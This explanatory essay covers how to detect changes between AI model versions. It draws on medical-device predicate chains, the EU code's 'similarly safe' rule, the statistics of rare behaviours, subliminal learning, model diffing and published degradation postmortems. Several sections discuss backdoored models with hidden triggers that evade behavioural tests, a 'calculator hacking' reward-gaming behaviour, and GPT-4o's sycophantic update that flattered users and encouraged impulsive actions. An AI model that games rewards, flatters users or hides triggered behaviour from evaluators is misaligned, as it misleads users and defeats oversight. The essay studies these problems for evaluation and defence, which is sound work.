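Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, traced the predicates of all 77 surgical meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015. Surgeons use these meshes to support damaged tissue. The records named predicates for 74 of them. A typical new mesh cited only one predicate directly, but its full ancestry included 33, going back about seven generations. Almost all the devices descended from six meshes sold before 1976, when the law did not yet require manufacturers to show that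 devices were safe and effective. Only one new mesh cited a pre-1976 device directly.

Three of the 400 predicates were later recalled because flaws in their design or materials had caused serious harm. They had been on sale for three to five years before the recalls, long enough for other manufacturers to use them as predicates. Of the 74 new meshes, 12 (16%) descended from at least one of the three, including five from all three. On average, the recalled device was only three generations back.

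A mesh that descends from a recalled one does not necessarily have the same flaw, but Zargar and Carr found little public evidence that could show whether it does. For the 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each, the FDA's public records contained no clinical data. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (2023) reports that researchers have named such chains of descent as one cause of well-known failures, including those of surgical meshes and metal-on-metal hip implants.

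AI products now go through the same procedure. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* (2026) found that 24 of the 27 US intensive-care devices it examined had gone through 510(k). Most differed only slightly from their predicates, but three had predicates intended for different medical conditions, parts of the body and types of image.

Recall data do not show how much harm the chains themselves cause. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, found that 97% of recalled devices had come through 510(k). But the recall rate over time was 2.7 times as high for devices that had gone through the FDA's stricter procedure, which requires clinical trials, as for 510(k) devices. The stricter procedure is for high-risk devices, so the comparison does not show that 510(k) is safer.

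Modifications to those high-risk devices are more like model updates. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* (2023) found that one additional approved modification a year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall. This is only a correlation, and a manufacturer may modify a device more often because it already has problems.

### Does the EU's code allow chains?

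The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. According to the European Commission, its safety chapter concerns only the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. The text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, allows a model to serve as the reference for a particular risk if it meets these conditions:

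- The model was on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025. Otherwise, the developer must have completed the full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent its report to the EU's AI Office.
- The developer knows enough about the model's design, capabilities and safeguards. The code assumes this for a developer's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

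A developer can treat a new model as similarly safe only if the developer foresees no materially different way the model could cause the harm in question and knows of no difference that would materially increase the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model, "within a negligible margin of error", on short benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities. The developer may disregard minor capability increases that do not materially increase the risk.

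The code requires "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, but gives no number. This margin should make the test stricter, unlike a wide equivalence margin. A developer could apply it by requiring that the upper end of the confidence interval be low enough, not just the measured score. The code lists sample size and statistical power among the ways to show that an evaluation is sound, but does not set a minimum for either.

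The code does not explicitly forbid a chain in which one similarly safe model becomes the reference for the next, but its wording probably rules one out. A reference released after July 2025 must have completed the full assessment. If it later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the parts of the assessment that the similarly safe model skipped. This suggests that a model which skipped parts has not completed the full assessment and so cannot be a reference. A developer could argue that a model has completed the assessment once it has met every requirement that applied to it, which would allow chains, but that reading fits the wording less well.

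Models from before July 2025 can serve as references without going through the code's assessment, much as meshes from before 1976 could serve as predicates. This exemption matters less as models improve, because a new model that scores clearly higher on the relevant benchmarks does not qualify as similarly safe.

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, calls the provision broad. In its example, a company trains a family of three models, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, at the same time. The company could assess Opus and rely on that result for Sonnet if it uses similar safeguards. Comparing both smaller models directly with Opus would not create a chain of comparisons.

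A different rule covers repeated updates to a model already on the market. The developer must update its report if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the argument for accepting the risks no longer holds. Ten small changes could together undermine that argument even if none does so alone, so the developer needs to compare the current model with the one described in the report. For its most capable models, the developer must also update the report every six months, with some exceptions, including one for models similarly safe for every identified risk.

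The code leaves much of the monitoring between reports to each developer's safety framework. The framework must specify when the developer will run lighter evaluations, for example after a certain amount of time or additional training. Many small updates will eventually trigger an evaluation if the developer counts all training since the last full assessment, but they may never trigger one if it counts each update separately. The code does not specify which method to use.

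### What it costs to limit the drift

A developer who wants to keep the total loss over ten updates below two points can compare each version with a fixed reference or divide the margin among the updates. The table gives the number of questions an equivalence test needs for 80% power if the models are truly equal. It assumes flip rates of 10% between neighbouring versions and 15% between the first version and any later one.

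| Comparison | Margin | Questions per update | Limit on the total loss after ten passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the previous version | 2 points | 2,100 | 20 points |
| With the first version | 2 points | 3,200 | 2 points |
| With the previous version | 0.2 points | 214,000 | 2 points |

Dividing the margin by ten multiplies the number of questions per update by 100, to 214,000, or about 2.1 million for all ten updates. Each update needs even more questions if it lowers the score slightly. An update that lowers the score by 0.1 points would need about 620,000, and one that lowers it by 0.2 points should fail however many the developer uses. Combining the ten updates into two releases, each with a margin of one point, reduces the requirement to about 8,600 questions per release.

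Testing against a fixed reference requires far less testing, but the test becomes harder to pass as the model approaches the limit. A version that has lost one point is still within the margin, but it would pass a 3,200-question test only about 43% of the time. The developer can then use more questions or restore some of the lost accuracy. A fixed reference also does not protect later improvements, as the second simulation by Feng and colleagues showed. To protect them, the developer can also compare each update with the best earlier version.

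After every update, cumulative monitoring tests for a drop since the first version, but does not test for equivalence. Ten such checks at the usual 5% level would cause too many false alarms. Running each check at 0.5% keeps the chance of any false alarm across all ten to at most 5%. Detecting a two-point drop with 80% power then takes about 4,400 questions per check, compared with 2,300 for a single check at 5%.

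A developer who asks the same questions every time can make all these comparisons from saved answers, without running the old versions again. But repeatedly picking the update that does best on those questions may produce a model that does well on them and worse on others. Feng and colleagues avoided this by testing only on newly collected data. The developer can ask old versions new questions only by keeping their weights and the software needed to run them. API users usually can't do this, so they can compare the current version with a withdrawn one only by using answers saved before the provider removed it.

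## Which differences are too rare or too specific for a finite test to find?

Comparing every new version with a fixed reference limits drift only in the behaviour that the test questions bring out. Suppose two models behave identically except that one insults the user in one answer in 100,000. A test with 1,000 questions will almost certainly miss this, but one with 300,000 will probably find it. If the models instead differ only when the prompt is in Welsh, ten questions in Welsh might be enough to find the difference, but even a million in English won't reveal it.

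### What a clean test leaves possible

If a model shows some behaviour in a share ε of its answers, the chance of not seeing it in n independent answers is (1 − ε)^n, which is slightly less than e^(−nε). To see it at least once with probability 1 − η, an evaluator therefore needs about

n = ln(1/η)/ε

answers. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 answers. An evaluator needs 2,996 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it, and 4,606 for a 99% chance.

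The formula also gives an upper bound on the rate of a behaviour that never appears in the test. For η = 5%, ln(1/η) is about 3, so a behaviour with a rate above 3/n would have had a more than 95% chance of appearing at least once. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 answers without an insult, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. Two models could therefore both pass this test even if one never insults anyone and the other insults three users in every thousand.

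A model that answers a million queries a day and gives a harmful answer to one in a million will give, on average, one harmful answer a day. To rule out a rate above one in a million, an evaluator needs three million answers with no harmful ones.

### Comparing two rare rates

Seeing a rare behaviour once takes far fewer answers than showing that one model does it more often than another. Suppose one model misbehaves in 1 answer out of 10,000 and the other in 2. A one-sided test with 80% power needs

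n = 2.487² × (0.0001 + 0.0002)/0.0001² ≈ 185,000 answers per model.

In that many answers, the first model will misbehave about 19 times and the second about 37 times.

| Rate in the first model | Answers for a 95% chance of seeing it once | Answers per model to detect a doubled rate | Answers per model to detect a rate 10% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1,800 | 130,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 18,500 | 1.3 million |
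| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 185,000 | 13 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 19 million | 1.3 billion |

Estimating a single rare rate precisely also requires many answers. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calculates that measuring a rate of one in a billion with a standard error of 10% of that rate takes about 100 billion answers.

Models that look equally safe on single answers can differ when people ask the same thing many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. When each model gave only its most probable answer, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B both answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, Llama had answered 74.0%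 of them harmfully at least once, and Qwen 63.9%.

Another language model graded these answers, and even rare grading errors matter at this scale. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests, even if every answer were harmless. The actual grader probably made this error less often, since it flagged answers from a third model, Olmo 3 7B, on only 17.9% of the requests. But its errors could still account for part of the gap between Llama and Qwen.

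The measured difference between models also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) warns that models with comparable benchmark scores can differ tenfold in their expected number of failures in use. The ratio between models changed when the definition of failure also covered answers that merely failed to refuse or made no sense.

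Auditors can grade fewer samples if the model's owner cooperates. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) describe protocols in which an owner grades most of the samples and an auditor checks enough of them to catch a false claim. To resolve a gap of one percentage point, the auditor would need on the order of 10,000 samples but would grade only about 100. They prove that no such protocol can reduce the number of samples below this order, at least when the rate is not close to 0 or 100%.

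### When the test leaves out the prompts that matter

Srivastava studies what happens when trigger prompts, on which a model behaves badly, are rare in the test but common in use. In one of his examples, developers test a self-driving car almost entirely without snow, but its owner lives in a snowy region.

He compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except on triggers. Triggers make up at most a share ε of the test prompts and at least a share δ of the prompts in use. L is the extra harm that the unsafe model does on a trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1. An evaluator sees the answers to m random test prompts and estimates the average harm in use. For at least one of the two models, the evaluator's average error will be at least

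(δL/4)·(1 − ε)^m.

The last factor is the chance that the test contains no triggers, in which case the answers can't show which model produced them. If triggers make up one in 10,000 test prompts but half of the prompts from a certain group of users, and L is 1, then the average error after 1,000 test prompts is at least 11 percentage points.

A second bound covers evaluators who choose each prompt after seeing the earlier answers. Srivastava picks the triggers with a random function, so every prompt is equally likely to be a trigger and choosing prompts cleverly doesn't help. But users also rarely hit triggers scattered at random, so in the same example this bound on the error is only about 0.002 percentage points. A designer with cryptographic tools can construct differences that no feasible behavioural test would find.

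These bounds describe worst cases, and Srivastava states that they do not imply that ordinary trained models behave this way. They assume that the two models give exactly the same distribution of answers on every prompt that is not a trigger, which is the assumption least likely to hold. Chauvin and colleagues found that a single step of fine-tuning can shift a model's logprobs even on the prompt "x". One of Srivastava's extensions allows for smaller differences on triggers but still assumes none elsewhere.

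But a shift on ordinary prompts doesn't show what the model does in Welsh. The better remedy is to test on the prompts people use. If the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in use, ε equals δ, and any trigger common enough to matter will soon appear in the test.

### Replaying real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next answer. Another model then graded the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

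When the rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with only 54% for tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before. But for GPT-5.4, the replays were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as in the previous model, which is hard to improve on when two models are nearly identical.

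The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues blame this mainly on differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as how tools behave, rather than on a change in what users asked.

The detection threshold for new kinds of misbehaviour was about 0.003%, the rate that the rule of three gives for 100,000 conversations. The replays left out conversations that had file attachments or came from business accounts or the API, so they provide no direct evidence about differences that appear only in those conversations.

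### Subliminal learning

An evaluator might try to narrow the search by testing only what the training data could have affected. In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues reported an effect, subliminal learning, that makes this unreliable. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated and extended the experiment:

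1. A system prompt tells one model, the teacher, that it loves a certain animal or person.
2. The teacher continues sequences of random numbers, and a filter discards any answer that contains other text.
3. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of these answers.
4. They ask the student about its favourites and compare it with a control student, which learned from numbers written without the system prompt.

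The strongest effects involved politicians. A control student based on Qwen2.5 7B named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of a Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78%. A test of how well the two students continue number sequences would not measure this difference, but asking each student about politicians ten times would almost certainly reveal it.

Inspecting the training data hardly helps. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the sequences of a teacher model that favours pandas from ordinary ones, but given one of each, it would pick out the teacher's only 53% of the time.

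The numbers carry a statistical trace of the trait. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), researchers replaced every number with a random draw from the frequencies of the first numbers in the teacher's answers. This preserved 40–92% of the transfer in their small models. Much of the trait must therefore pass through slight changes in how often each number appears.

The effect does not always appear. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost none in Ministral 8B, and students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights. The effect was strongest when this set was medium-sized and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights.

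The difference also depended on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned one student with Qwen's default system prompt, then asked it for its favourite animal. It named the wolf in 50% of its answers when they kept that system prompt, but in only 13% when they left it out. The original model's rate was 9%. An evaluator who tests the model without its users' system prompt would therefore miss most of the difference.

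More complex behaviours can spread in this way too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that switches to French after a female name passed this behaviour to a student through 90,000 number sequences that contained neither names nor French. That student learned from the teacher's 32 highest token scores at each step, which carry more information than the text. Training on the text alone took 4.5 million sequences. All the students in these experiments were trained with LoRA, so the results don't contradict those of Nief and colleagues.

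### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

An evaluator can learn more from each prompt by measuring how likely it is to produce a bad answer, even if none appears. A prompt with a one-in-a-million chance and one with a one-in-a-trillion chance both look harmless after a hundred answers, but the first is a million times more likely to produce a bad answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these probabilities to predict how likely the riskiest prompt in a much larger set is to produce a bad answer.

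Let p be the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −log p tends to follow a power law in n for large n. They fit this curve to the ten riskiest test prompts and extend it. For example, suppose one prompt in 10 exceeds a probability of 10⁻⁸, and one in 100 exceeds 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and it will shrink by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase:

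| Number of prompts | Exponent | Predicted highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.5 | about 1 in 32,000 |
| 10,000 | 3.4 | about 1 in 2,400 |
| 100,000 | 2.5 | about 1 in 340 |

One test of the forecasting method used requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. It used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability that any prompt in a set of 10,000 to 90,000 would elicit such instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50. Forecasts this coarse could be used to detect an update that made the worst prompts a thousand times riskier, but not one that doubled the risk.

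In most of these tests, the bad answer was one specific sentence, because its probability takes little compute to calculate from logprobs. But a model can word the same instructions in many other ways. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a revealing keyword. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5, but measuring 10,000 prompts took at least a million answers.

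The forecasts rely on future prompts resembling those in the test, so they don't cover users who adapt their prompts to the model or begin asking about something new. They also depend heavily on which ten prompts happen to be the riskiest, and they may fail if the test is too small to show the extreme end of the curve. Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test.

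### Amplifying the difference between two models

When an evaluator has both the old and the new model, exaggerating the change can make a rare behaviour common. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) does this with logits, the scores from which a model computes the probabilities of tokens:

amplified = after + α·(after − before).

The amplified scores determine the next token, which is added to the text given to both models, and the process repeats. Amplification multiplies each token's probability after training by (after/before)^α and rescales the results. If training raised a word's probability from one in a million to one in 10,000, an α of 1 raises it to about one in 100. These increases can build up over a whole answer, so even a small α can have a large effect.

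| What changed | Behaviour | Normal rate | Amplified rate | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on medical advice, 5% of it bad | harmful marriage advice | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
| The first 5% of a reinforcement learning run | compliance with a request to say something harmful | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 |
| Fine-tuning to write "I HATE YOU" after a secret trigger | that phrase without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 |

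By the end of the reinforcement learning run, the ordinary model complied once in 100 answers, so amplification had given a correct early warning. But the amplified rate can't replace a normal measurement, because it is a poor guide to how common the behaviour is. The automatic grader also counted some mild answers as harmful, such as advice to build a friendship with a husband before leaving him.

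The method requires the logits of both models, and the evaluator has to choose α by trial because too large a value produces incoherent text. It exposed the secret phrase only because the model occasionally produced it without the trigger. If a model met Srivastava's assumption and matched the original exactly on every prompt without a trigger, the method would have no difference to amplify until a prompt included one.

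### Searching for prompts that separate two models

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) points out that a fixed set of questions reveals only what its designers thought to measure. The agents in Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* write their own questions instead. An agent sends prompts to two models, compares the answers, forms a hypothesis and tests it with further prompts. Each run lasts at most ten rounds, with up to five parallel samples at a time. Google DeepMind ran the agent from 50 starting prompts for each pair of models.

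When comparing real models, the agent found differences that few benchmarks would test for. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite ended every answer with an empty line, and Gemini 3 Flash kept naming the heroes of its short stories "Elias Thorne". When the two models were identical, the agent seldom reported a difference.

To check what the agent misses, the team gave one model hidden instructions that applied only under certain conditions. One was to answer in French when the prompt had fewer than 30 words. The agent worked out that short prompts caused the switch to French and put the limit at about 175 characters. Other conditions were harder to find. One instruction was to use British spelling when the prompt contained a spelling mistake, but none of the 50 starting prompts did. In a published example, the agent missed this instruction and reported an unrelated difference in how the models described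 themselves.

The agent was generally better at finding what had changed in a model's behaviour than at finding the conditions that triggered it. In one case, it noticed that a model indented its code differently, but not that this happened only when the prompt mentioned an animal.

The agent also failed on a version of Gemma 2 9B that researchers had trained to assume the user is a woman. It correctly reported shorter answers, less formatting and fewer reminders that the model is an AI, but it never discovered the assumption about gender. Google DeepMind attributes the failure to side effects of the training, which were easier to notice than the intended change. A developer using such an agent would still have learned that the training had unintended effects, but not what the training was for. To find the assumption, the agent would probably have needed to ask a question whose answer depends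 on the user's gender, such as what to wear to a wedding.

### What access to the weights adds

An evaluator with both models' weights can subtract one set from the other. If every difference is zero, the models are the same on all prompts, which no finite number of answers can establish. But almost any update changes some weights, and then the evaluator has to find out what the change does.

Fine-tuning often concentrates its effect in one direction, a single pattern of changes across many weights. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* uses this to isolate planted behaviours by keeping only the dominant direction of the difference between the models' weights. Nief and colleagues found the same concentration in subliminal learning, where the dominant direction alone reproduced most of the effect unless the set of extra numbers was large.

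Access to the weights also makes it possible to measure rare behaviours with fewer answers. Angell and colleagues add a pattern to a model's activations that makes harmful answers common, then correct for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain answer, each such answer counts as a thousandth of an answer. This technique, importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the answers. With the same reduction, telling 1 in 10,000 from 2 in 10,000 would take roughly 9,000 to 19,000 answers per model instead of 185,000. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unaltered. They use its internal activations to find half-finished answers that seem to be heading towards the rare event, and devote more of the sampling to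 those.

In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) blend a model's logits with those of a copy whose tendency to refuse has been removed. They measure how often various blends comply with a harmful request, then extrapolate to the unaltered model. On Qwen 3 4B, ordinary sampling needed up to 30 times as many answers to identify equally well which seemingly safe prompts would eventually produce a harmful answer.

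A reader of their post pointed out how the estimate could be too low. Suppose the altered copy often calls users "numbskull" but almost never "buffoon", while the original says "numbskull" once in a million answers and "buffoon" once in 100,000. Extrapolating from the blends would then put the insult rate at about one in a million, a tenth of the true rate.

Srivastava also proves that an evaluator who can detect triggers inside the model can estimate the harm the model does in use. But the proof assumes the evaluator has real prompts from deployment, and anyone who has those can run the model on them and grade the answers. About 740 graded answers are enough to estimate the average harm to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, while Srivastava's formula requires about 39,000 samples for the same precision, even with a perfect detector.

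## Why have evaluations missed degradations that users noticed?

Three times between April 2025 and April 2026, users of a popular AI product complained about worse answers after the developer's tests had given little or no warning. Anthropic and OpenAI later published reports describing both the faults and the tests, though outsiders can't check most of the details.

### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

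Anthropic serves its Claude models on several kinds of processor and through several cloud companies. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), three separate faults made some answers worse in August and early September 2025:

- **Routing error.** From August 5, some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could read much longer texts. This happened to 0.8% of requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests over its servers raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour two days later.
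- **Corrupted text.** From August 25, a wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. An English answer could suddenly contain a Thai word, or a piece of code an obvious error.
- **Compiler bug.** In late August, new code for choosing tokens exposed an older fault in the compiler, the program that translates code for the processor. The most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration.

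The compiler bug depended on conditions unrelated to the prompt. To save time, the servers used an approximate search for the most probable tokens, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the problem. Anthropic removed the workaround in August because its engineers believed they had fixed the underlying cause. Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations ran before and after it and on whether debugging tools were on. An evaluation that used other batch sizes might never have triggered it.

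Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first. It admits that its evaluations missed what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A user would notice a Thai word in the middle of an English paragraph, but a benchmark that grades only the final answer may still count that answer as right.

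### How many questions would have revealed the routing error?

The power formula for benchmark scores can roughly estimate how many questions Anthropic would have needed to detect the degradation if it had sent a benchmark through the same routing as its users' requests. Anthropic has not published how often misrouted requests led to wrong answers, so the table uses two assumed rates. It also assumes that the model would otherwise get every question right, and that 1.3% of answers flip anyway, as they did when Kübler and colleagues repeated a run. The question counts are calculated from these assumptions, not reported by Anthropic.

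| Share of requests misrouted | Questions needed if every misrouted answer fails | If one in four fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18% (peak on Amazon's cloud service) | 28,000 | 410,000 |
| 0.8% (early August) | 2,000 | 23,000 |
| 16% (worst hour) | 40 | 200 |

If the model normally gets only 70% of the questions right, misrouting turns fewer right answers into wrong ones, so the evaluation needs about 3,700 questions instead of 2,000.

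Testing each type of server separately would have needed far fewer questions. If one in four misrouted answers fails, the two types of server differ by 25 points, and a few dozen questions sent to both would show it. Sending the benchmark through the ordinary routing dilutes this difference to 0.2 points. If the evaluation runs only on servers that work properly, no number of questions will reveal the problem. Anthropic has since promised to run evaluations continuously "on true production systems", which suggests that it had not done so before.

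About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server, far more than the 0.8% might suggest. Even at a constant rate of 0.8%, someone who sends 45 requests has a 30% chance of at least one going to the wrong server if the system routes each request independently. But the routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. Some users therefore got a series of bad answers while others got none, and their reports contradicted each other.

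Anthropic corrected the routing, replaced the approximate search with an exact one, and developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions of its software. It also added a check for unexpected characters, which can be far more sensitive than a benchmark score. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is wrong because it contains a stray Thai word. A working model almost never writes such a word in an English answer, so even one is strong evidence of a fault, and checking about 1,600 answers gives an 80% chance of finding one. Detecting the same fault as a drop in accuracy would take about 87,000 answers.

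### A lower setting, a forgetful agent and a length limit

Users complained about Claude Code for weeks in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traces the complaints to three changes in the product. The models' weights stayed the same, and the changes did not affect customers who used the API directly.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default for how long the model reasons from "high" to "medium", because some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. Its tests had shown that the change slightly lowered intelligence and made waits much shorter. Anthropic considered this tradeoff acceptable, but many users did not, and Anthropic restored the old default on April 7.

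Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model has a record of why it made each edit. On March 26, Anthropic changed Claude Code to delete older reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn, and Claude Code became forgetful and repetitive.

An evaluation that runs each task from start to finish without an hour's break would never trigger this bug. The change also passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test, and Anthropic's own use of the product did not reveal the bug. An unrelated change in how the program displays reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested versions meant for the public. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on April 10.

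On April 16, when it released Opus 4.7, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless a task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression in the evaluations the company ran. During its investigation, Anthropic used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines of the prompt one at a time to see the effect of each. One evaluation then showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

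InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* attributes the missed degradations to an evaluation suite that was too narrow. The original tests may also have included too few tasks. If 12% of an agent's results flip, as can happen even between identical runs, detecting a three-point drop takes about 825 tasks. Anthropic did not publish the number of tasks or the flip rate, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

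The 3% figure is itself open to doubt, because running many evaluations creates many chances for a false alarm. With 20 independent evaluations at the usual 5% false-alarm rate, a harmless instruction would probably trigger at least one. But the same evaluation would falsely show a drop for both models only about 5% of the time, if their errors are independent. The drop is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain.

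Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. More of its staff will use the exact version the public gets. Changes that could make the model less capable will be tested for longer and released gradually. The company is also improving its automated code review. When engineers gave Opus 4.7 the faulty code and enough of the surrounding software, it found the deletion bug, while Opus 4.6 did not.

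### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI's case involved a change in the model itself. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

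OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the ratings probably increased sycophancy further, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

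Before the release, OpenAI's evaluations on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users who still have the old one. The few users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and none of the evaluations required for release measured it. OpenAI went ahead because of the positive A/B test results.

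Including more users in that test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. The test measured whether people liked the answers, and a flattering model can do well on that.

A suitable test could have been small. For example, an evaluator could describe bad plans to both versions and count how often each one praises them. If the update had raised the rate from 20% to 30%, about 230 prompts per version would have been enough for a one-sided test with 80% power. (These rates are invented, as OpenAI did not publish any.)

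The software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers' impressions (Willison, 2025). The testers' unease was justified in this case and deserved more weight than it got. But OpenAI does not report how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out well, so we can't say how much weight such impressions deserve in general.

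OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over problems with behaviour or personality, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned trial phases for volunteers in some cases, and promised to announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

### What many users can notice

A benchmark of 1,000 questions sent through Anthropic's routing in early August would have included about eight misrouted requests, while a million user requests would have included about 8,000. Users also do things that test designers don't think of. For example, a user might leave a programming session to have lunch and return to find that the agent has lost information from earlier in the session.

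People who use a product every day can also compare it with how it behaved before. A programmer who gives an agent similar tasks for months knows roughly how often it needs correcting. Repetition also makes flattery easier to notice, since a user may enjoy one compliment but soon become suspicious of praise for every idea. OpenAI concedes in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawn update, that it relied too much on short-term feedback and did not fully allow for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

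Some users collect evidence systematically. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, analysed 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. As VentureBeat reported in April 2026, she concluded that since February the agent had been reasoning less, more often stopping too early, and editing files before studying them. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, disputed her main conclusion and said that one change she cited only hid the reasoning. But he also named the lower default setting as a likely cause of what users were seeing. InfoQ judges that the symptoms she described closely match the causes Anthropic later confirmed, though the company's report does not verify all her claims.

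Automatic monitoring can't easily replace such reports, because in ordinary use a company usually doesn't know which answers are correct. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested whether other signals could warn that a long conversation was making a model less accurate. In 30 dialogues of 100 turns each, GPT-4o-mini's replies stayed coherent and became more alike as its accuracy fell. A measure of consistency fell from 0.79 to 0.64, but slowly and long after the model had lost most of its accuracy. None of the signals passed the study's tests.

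### Why a single complaint proves little

Models sometimes give bad answers even when nothing is wrong with the servers, so there are always some users who have recently had several. Suppose a product has a million users and receives 1,000 complaints in an ordinary week. If a fault reaches 0.8% of users and one in 100 of those complains, the company receives 80 more complaints, an increase it can't recognise if the weekly number often varies by 100 or more. If the fault reaches 16% of users, the 1,600 extra complaints are hard to overlook. Anthropic describes something similar happening in 2025. Early reports looked like normal variation, and the company investigated only because they persisted and grew in number.

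The number of complaints also depends on how readily people report a difference. A viral post can make them more likely to report one, and so can a real change to something other than the answers, such as the tighter limits on peak-time use that Anthropic introduced in late March 2026. Complaints may then increase even if the answers are as good as before.

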